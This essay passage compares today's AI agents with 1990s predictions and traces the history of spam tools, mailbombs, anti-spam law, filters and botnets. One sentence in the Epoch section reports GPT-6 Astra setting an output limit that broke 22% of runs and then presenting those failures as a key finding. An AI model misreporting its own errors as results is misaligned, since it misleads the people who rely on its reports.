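Companies now sell the digital butlers. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), the company introduced Dots on September 29. These agents keep working between conversations, and each has its own cloud computer. The owner sets a goal, connects the necessary apps and decides what the agent may do without asking. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* that on December 2 OpenAI opened Dots, previously limited to a $100 plan, to subscribers paying $20 a month. With the right access, Dots can browse the web, send e-mail and make purchases. Their main rival is Meta's Muse, and Parvez (2026) notes in *OpenAI Dot vs. Meta Muse* that both products can access their owners' e-mail, logins and calendars.

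These are much closer to what Maes described than anything on sale in 1997. In another 1995 remark in the Elon University collection, she predicted that people would ask who was responsible when an agent bought something its owner did not want, and the newer systems make that question urgent.

Software has replaced the student in the dorm room for the kind of question HumanSearch usually received. Leonard had wondered whether a program could ever "know what a question means", but that is no longer much of an obstacle for everyday requests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of the model that first powered Dots, lists online research and written summaries among its uses and demonstrates finding a pediatrician and hunting for an apartment. In the company's simulations on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, the model scored 72.6% at roughly 40 minutes per task, while HumanSearch allowed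 itself two days to answer a question.

Cost has remained an obstacle, now because of the computing power that agents need. An OpenAI executive told Fortune in November that Dots were "compute-heavy" and that the company would need a breakthrough in efficiency to offer them widely. By early December, Forlini reports, OpenAI said it had made one, with its newer GPT-6.2 Sol model costing about one-seventh as much as GPT-6 Astra on harder everyday tasks. The cost of a student's time cannot fall that much in a few months.

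Leonard's verdict still holds for harder research. Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, gave leading models tasks from its own work and graded them by the standards it applies to employees. Using outside graders with a fixed standard also avoids some of Lanier's difficulty, because they have not adjusted their expectations to suit the agent. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) reported in October, in *We tried to automate Epoch*, that the two best models met 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of that work if a person had submitted it. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set an output limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then presented the failures as a key finding about the models it was testing.

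The models did better at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at open-ended work that called for judgement. Hong and colleagues found that the models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into workable experiments. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested those two newer models and four others, and none met the employee standard.

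Epoch's tasks come from a single organization and are far harder than finding song lyrics, so they are weak evidence of whether Dots can book a dentist appointment. But they do show that someone able to do the research is still needed to find and correct the mistakes in an almost acceptable report. Epoch has already handed over part of one job, making basic charts, because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try.

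## Spam, mailbombs and the turn to law

In September 1997, the month Leonard's book came out, Salon published *Spam bombers* (1997), his investigation of the programmers who made spam possible. Spam is unwanted messages sent in bulk, and by then most of it arrived by e-mail. The online version of the article has no byline and is dated October 4, but in *Spam-a-rama*, Rosenberg (2002), the Salon editor who assigned the story, identifies Leonard as the writer and dates it to September. That date fits the text better, since Leonard mentions a program due to go on sale that month. A companion piece about defences, which Salon ran under the same headline, also has no byline. It is probably Leonard's too, because it draws on the same sources and describes the writer's own attempts to stop the spam.

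### The trade in spam tools

Neil Albala had written Floodgate, one of the first commercial programs for bulk e-mail. He answered Leonard's first message and was gloomy, though Leonard had expected him to be hiding from angry recipients and pleased with business. "It's the end of an era," Albala said. America Online and other large providers were blocking bulk mail, courts were ruling against spammers, and sales of his $400 program had plummeted that spring.

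Leonard suspected that Albala was simply losing customers to newer programs, such as Stealth Mass Mailer and Extractor Pro. His own daily spam nearly doubled while he worked on the story. The trade had also become specialized. Extractors collected addresses, list cleaners removed the dead ones, bulk mailers sent the messages, and cloaking software disguised the sender. Customers who didn't want to collect addresses could buy 25 million of them, at prices starting at $19.95.

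Much, perhaps most, of the spam Leonard received advertised tools for sending more spam. Scott Mueller, who ran systems for a San Francisco internet provider and campaigned against junk e-mail, thought this showed that there was little money in spam. He argued that anyone who made good money from it would not want to equip competitors. That argument is a little hasty, since people often sell tools to profitable trades.

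The figures Leonard got from Sanford Wallace, the self-proclaimed "spam king", suggest how such a business could survive on poor results. Wallace said his company, CyberPromo, sent 25 million messages a day for 11,000 clients and would take in more than $2 million that year. If so, the average client paid around $180 a year, and one cent of revenue covered about 45 messages. At those prices a client could sell almost nothing and still afford to try again. Wallace had every reason to exaggerate, though. In 2002 Rosenberg doubted a similar claim by a "spam queen", who told the Wall Street Journal she would earn $200,000 that year. The only mailing in the article that had paid well was an advertisement for anti-spam software, which earned $1,555 in commissions in a week.

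CyberPromo attracted clients mainly because it had its own mail servers, so they did not risk losing their accounts with ordinary providers. It bought its internet connection from a company called Agis, which Leonard described as deaf to complaints. Leonard's account was soon out of date. By September 25, Wallace was no longer online, and *Why the Web's \`Spam King' has had his chips* (Arthur, 1997) explained why in The Independent.

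### Finding addresses and hiding the sender

A spambot crawls the Web as a search engine does, but it looks for e-mail addresses, which it recognizes by the pattern of some characters, an @ sign and a domain name. The companion piece reported that spambots had proliferated in 1997 and that some mailed every address they found. Other extractors worked through Usenet posts or the member lists of online services. Key Information Services (1997) began a bulk message that June by telling recipients it had found their addresses on a web page. The sender also put its own address, which began with "floodgate", in the "To" line, so nobody could see who else had received the message.

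Matching by shape is crude. Brunton's history *Spam* (2013) describes a later harvester that gathered almost a million addresses. About half were duplicates, and a tenth were not addresses, including some that ended in ".jpg" like a picture file. The waste hardly mattered, because an extra message cost the sender almost nothing.

PC Magazine (2003) explained that the spammer then needed a server to carry the mail and a way to avoid blame for it, because nearly all providers closed spammers' accounts. The design of e-mail helped with both. The sender's software filled in the return address, and a receiving server had no reliable way to check it. Many servers would also pass on mail for strangers. Stealth Mass Mailer connected to somebody else's server and sent it the message and the list of recipients. That server then delivered the spam, and anyone who traced it found the server's owner first.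 Opponents called this practice hijacking.

A false return address could also harm a bystander, because undeliverable copies bounce back to the address's owner. The Austin Chronicle's *The Fight Against Unsolicited E-mail* (1997) opens with Tracy LaQuey Parker checking her mail on April 1, 1997. She found 5,500 messages, up from about 50 the night before, and more were arriving every minute.

Forrest Dayton, who wrote Stealth Mass Mailer, told Leonard that he disapproved of hijacking but did not police his customers. He and Albala compared themselves to gun makers or sellers. Leonard answered with sarcasm. The comparison is weak for a program that let its users send mail through servers where they had no account.

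### Remove, filter or delete

Most spam by then invited recipients to reply with the word "remove". The companion piece's writer joined a "global remove" list run by CyberPromo and its allies, and received more spam afterwards. Anti-spam campaigners said a reply only confirmed that somebody read mail sent to the address. One person's experience doesn't prove this, particularly since spam was rising anyway, but many removal requests bounced because the return addresses were false.

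Recipients could set their mail programs to filter messages, and the piece suggested diverting anything that contained "remove", a word common in spam because spammers made a show of offering to take people off their lists. But a strict filter might also hide mail the user wanted, and spammers changed their addresses and wording faster than most people could update their settings. Filtering at the provider's server spared users the work but slowed down a machine that everybody shared.

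Ron Guilmette, a software engineer, planned to solve the updating problem with a program called Deadbolt. He had planted ordinary-looking addresses, which belonged to nobody, on web pages and in newsgroups. A message to one of them almost certainly came from a harvester, so the address forwarded it to a central database, and every copy of Deadbolt could then block the sender. Guilmette considered the spammers' tricks "extremely trivial" and doubted they had many more. Mueller thought blocking software could never keep up "unless we have true artificial intelligence".

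Leonard sided with Mueller. He wrote that spamming technology had the upper hand and was "feeding on itself in a mad, spiraling frenzy". This is hard to reconcile with a hopeful reading of the technodialectic in his new book. The spam trade grew because toolmakers competed for customers, and it would have continued even if nobody had built a defence.

### The attack on Salon

A year later, someone attacked the e-mail system at Salon, where Leonard worked. In *Bombs away*, published on September 18, 1998, Leonard describes finding 3,500 identical obscene messages in his e-mail, which an unknown sender had routed through a computer in the Czech Republic. This was mailbombing, the flooding of an address or server with messages to disrupt it. More messages arrived on Thursday afternoon, with homophobic rants and pornographic pictures. The only quick defence was to shut off all incoming mail,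 which Salon's technical staff did for several hours, causing the kind of disruption the attacker wanted.

Journalists who covered the internet had suffered mailbombs before, usually from hackers annoyed by an article about hacking. Leonard thought the attack on Salon was different because it was about national politics. Salon had been reporting on Kenneth Starr, the prosecutor investigating President Clinton, and Henry Hyde, a Republican congressman. Leonard called the motive "strictly partisan", although he did not explain how Salon knew the motive of someone it could not identify. His one clear precedent was from 1997, when mailbombs forced the Institute for Global Communications, a non-profit host for activists, to take down the website of a Basque autonomy group. Dozens of other sites then offered to carry copies.

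Leonard expected many more such attacks and thought it was "an easy step from spambot to warbot". Until then, he argued, few people angry enough about politics to attack a website had the skill to do it. Spam software had already let thousands of marketers send mail in quantities that once required a programmer, and he thought easier tools would likewise remove the need for skill in political attacks.

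A prepared site could handle a mailbomb easily, he added, but there were worse attacks, such as the SYN flood. To connect to a server, a computer sends an opening request, and the server replies and reserves some memory while it waits for confirmation. The attacker sends thousands of requests and never confirms any, until the server has no room for real visitors. Leonard thought somebody would eventually package this attack for people with no technical skill.

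### The case for a law

On October 30, 1998, in Salon's *The war for your e-mail box*, Leonard reported that many of the internet's veterans had changed their minds about government. "These days, a liberal is a libertarian who has been spammed," he wrote. Stanton McCandlish of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, had made the familiar argument in a newsgroup about e-mail abuse that technical solutions should stop spam at the source, with only minor changes to the law. Leonard thought that three years earlier the newsgroup's members would have attacked anyone who disagreed with McCandlish, but now they attacked him.

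Paul Vixie was the most telling convert because he ran one of the best technical defences. His Realtime Blackhole List contained the internet addresses of machines that sent spam or let others send it. Mail servers that used the list checked each connecting machine against it and refused mail from any that appeared there. This also blocked mail from a listed provider's innocent customers, whose complaints gave the provider a reason to reform. Leonard credited the list with forcing several providers to change their systems. According to Word to the Wise, Hotmail later adopted the list but added more filters within weeks.

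Vixie considered the list a stopgap. He told Leonard that a law was inevitable "because technical solutions did not work". A blacklist can only include machines that somebody has already caught, and a spammer who loses one relay can look for another. Usenet's defences were also under strain, and in 1998 the volunteers who cancelled spam there went on strike. InternetNews' *Anti-Spam Moratorium Targets ISPs* quotes a statement by their spokesman, Chris Lewis, who complained that more and more sites refused the cancels while still relying on the volunteers to remove spam before it reached them.

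Mueller, by then chairman of the Coalition Against Unsolicited Commercial E-mail, argued for legislation on the basis of property rights. The owner of a mail server may decide how others use it. A spammer uses the server without permission and at the owner's expense, so a ban resembles a law against trespassing, which even libertarians accept. His group supported a federal bill that would treat junk e-mail like junk faxes and penalize advertisers for every message.

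The Direct Marketing Association, the advertisers' trade body, replied that the internet was global and that no country could enforce such a law beyond its borders. This objection was serious, but it applied equally to the self-regulation the association preferred, because a spammer abroad who could ignore American law could ignore a voluntary code even more easily.

### Opt-out and opt-in

The newest attempt at self-regulation was SAFEeps, an opt-out list, which left advertisers free to write to anyone who had not refused. Its creator, Rodney Joffe, belonged to both the marketers' association and the internet industry. Nearly two years earlier, he had forwarded the association's request for ideas about an e-mail opt-out service to a mailing list of network operators. For $29.95, SAFEeps compared an advertiser's mailing list with its own and removed everyone who had opted out. Customers paid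 by credit card, so Joffe could identify and sue any who cheated.

After two weeks SAFEeps contained 45 million addresses. Most belonged to Hotmail and America Online, because the owner of a domain could opt out for every address in it. The total was therefore a poor measure of how many people had refused advertising. The marketers objected to these domain-wide opt-outs, saying that each consumer should make the choice. Joffe suspected them of relying on consumers' laziness to keep their lists long. The objection had some merit, since a subscriber might want advertisements that America Online had refused, but SAFEeps also let individuals register topics they wanted to hear about. And if Mueller was right about property, America Online could turn advertisers away from its own machines without anyone's consent.

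Most anti-spam campaigners rejected opt-out lists and wanted opt-in, under which advertisers must get a person's agreement before writing to them. Leonard found that opt-in was already a business. PostMaster Direct had nearly two million people on its lists and had taken in $3.5 million over the past year. Its founder, Rosalind Resnick, said that 5 to 15 percent of recipients responded, compared with about 1 percent for banner advertisements. She was describing her own company, but the figures suggest why consent could be worth paying for. She opposed both SAFEeps and legislation because she expected other advertisers to copy her.

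### The 2003 law

Vixie and Joffe both correctly predicted a federal law, although it took another five years. U.S. Congress' *CAN-SPAM Act of 2003* (2003) opens with findings, including an estimate that spam made up more than half of all e-mail, up from 7 percent in 2001. The findings also describe the harvesting programs and disguised senders that Leonard had reported on in 1997.

The act made it a crime to send bulk commercial mail through a computer without authorization, or to falsify the routing information that identifies its source. It defined bulk as more than 100 messages in a day, and the worst offences carried up to five years in prison. But it allowed unsolicited advertising under the opt-out rule, so a company could write to strangers until they told it to stop. It also overrode most state laws on spam, including a stricter California law that was about to take effect. FindLaw's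 *Congressional Cure-All For Consumers' Clogged Inboxes* attributes much of the industry's support to this override. The campaigners in Leonard's article had wanted nearly the opposite of what the act did.

Under the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, however, the act does not affect whether a provider may lawfully refuse to carry certain kinds of mail, so mail server owners could keep using blacklists and filters. M3AAWG (2015), an industry group that gave Joffe an award, credited his list, SAFEeps, with helping to shape parts of the act.

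An earlier case had already suggested that court orders alone would not stop a determined spammer. America Online won an injunction and $1.9 million against one in 1999, but MIT Technology Review's *Spam Wars* reports that he and his associates then sent another billion messages. Congress conceded in the act that federal legislation could not solve the problem without new technology and help from other countries. Vixie had said that technology could not solve it without law, so both sides of the 1998 argument were right that the other's remedy would not be enough alone.

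### Filters that learned

Technical defences did better after 1998 than Leonard's sources had expected. In April 2000 Salon described Brightmail, a company whose decoy mailboxes worked much like Guilmette's. When spam arrived in one, an employee wrote a filter for that message and sent it to all of Brightmail's customers. Grossman reports in *The spam wars* that America Online was eventually blocking up to 780 million junk messages a day, or about 22 for each account.

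Programmers also found a way around Mueller's requirement for true artificial intelligence. A statistical filter starts with messages already sorted into spam and wanted mail. It counts how often each word appears in the two groups, then scores a new message by the words in it, without interpreting their meaning. Jason Rennie had released an early program for classifying e-mail in 1996, the year before Mueller made his remark.

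Researchers had trouble finding realistic mail for testing, because people's e-mail is private. Brunton says many turned to the messages of Enron, a bankrupt energy company, after a federal regulator made them public in 2003. The cleaned collection held 200,399 messages from 158 people. Two researchers later suspected that they had wrongly marked betting pools, stock tips and religious mailings as spam, since Enron's staff may well have wanted them. Whether a message is unwanted depends on the recipient, so no list of forbidden words could have worked for everybody.

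Spammers adapted again. Some padded their advertisements with passages from Borges or Conan Doyle so that the ordinary words would outweigh the suspicious ones, a technique that Brunton calls "litspam". Others varied every message, which defeated filters written to match one fixed text.

This back-and-forth resembles the technodialectic of Leonard's book, in which attacks and defences provoke each other. His reporting is consistent with that claim but undercuts any suggestion that the defence catches up. A spammer profits if a tiny fraction of messages get through, while a filter has to stop nearly all of them without blocking mail the user wants. That imbalance existed in 1997 and has little to do with how sophisticated either side's programs are.

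### From spambot to warbot

Filters and the new law also changed who sent spam. In Brunton's account, the business passed to criminals who built botnets, networks of computers they had secretly infected and could control remotely. The best-studied botnet, Storm, spread in early 2007 through messages with a fake link to news of deadly storms in Europe. An infected computer sent an average of 152 messages a minute while its owner answered e-mail or played games. Storm had many thousands of these computers, and about 115 of them, running all day, could match the 25 million messages that Wallace had claimed for all of CyberPromo.

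Only about one in six of Storm's messages reached the filtering stage. The botnet's operators could afford this because other people paid for the machines and the electricity. They probably also rented out parts of the network, and they could direct all its traffic at a single target. They sometimes did this to security researchers who examined Storm, and could keep the researchers' servers offline for days.

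Leonard had predicted this step from spambot to warbot, and a political case followed within months. In April 2007 the Estonian government moved a Soviet war memorial from the centre of Tallinn, and traffic from around the world overwhelmed the websites of ministries, banks and newspapers. A monitoring company counted 128 separate attacks in two weeks. Brunton cautions, as Leonard's article does not, that security staff knew this kind of attack well and could deal with it after the first panic, but talk of "cyberwar" made it sound unprecedented.

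Leonard was also right that political and civic groups would become targets. *The 2025 Cloudflare Radar Year in Review* (Belson, 2025) lists "People and Society" as the most attacked sector on the network of Cloudflare, which protects websites. *Cloudflare reveals AI surge & Internet 'bot wars' in 2025* (Mitchell, 2025) describes this as a shift towards civil society organizations. However, attack counts do not show motives, and some of the attackers may have wanted money. The attacks are also far larger than any Leonard described. The largest flood Cloudflare recorded in 2025 reached 31.4 terabits per second, according to BetaNews' *Cloudflare report shows how AI bots, encryption, and growing attacks shaped the internet in 2025*.

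Spam has not gone away either. Kaspersky (2026), a security company, classed 44.99 percent of the world's e-mail in 2025 as spam, based on data from its own products. That is somewhat below the share Congress cited in 2003, but the two estimates used different methods, so the difference does not show a decline. Both describe mail in transit, before filters hide most of the spam from recipients.

Bots now also make up about half of web traffic. Imperva's *Bad Bot Report 2026* (2026) puts automated traffic at 53 percent in 2025, and Help Net Security's *Bad bots make up 40% of internet traffic* (2026) gives the report's figure for malicious bots, 40 percent of all traffic. Imperva sells protection against bots, but Cloudflare's data show a similar share. On December 2, 2025, people made 47 percent of the requests for web pages on its network, and bots of all kinds made the other 53 percent.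 The exact match is partly coincidence, since in early June the share of requests from bots other than AI crawlers was as much as 25 percentage points higher than the share from people.
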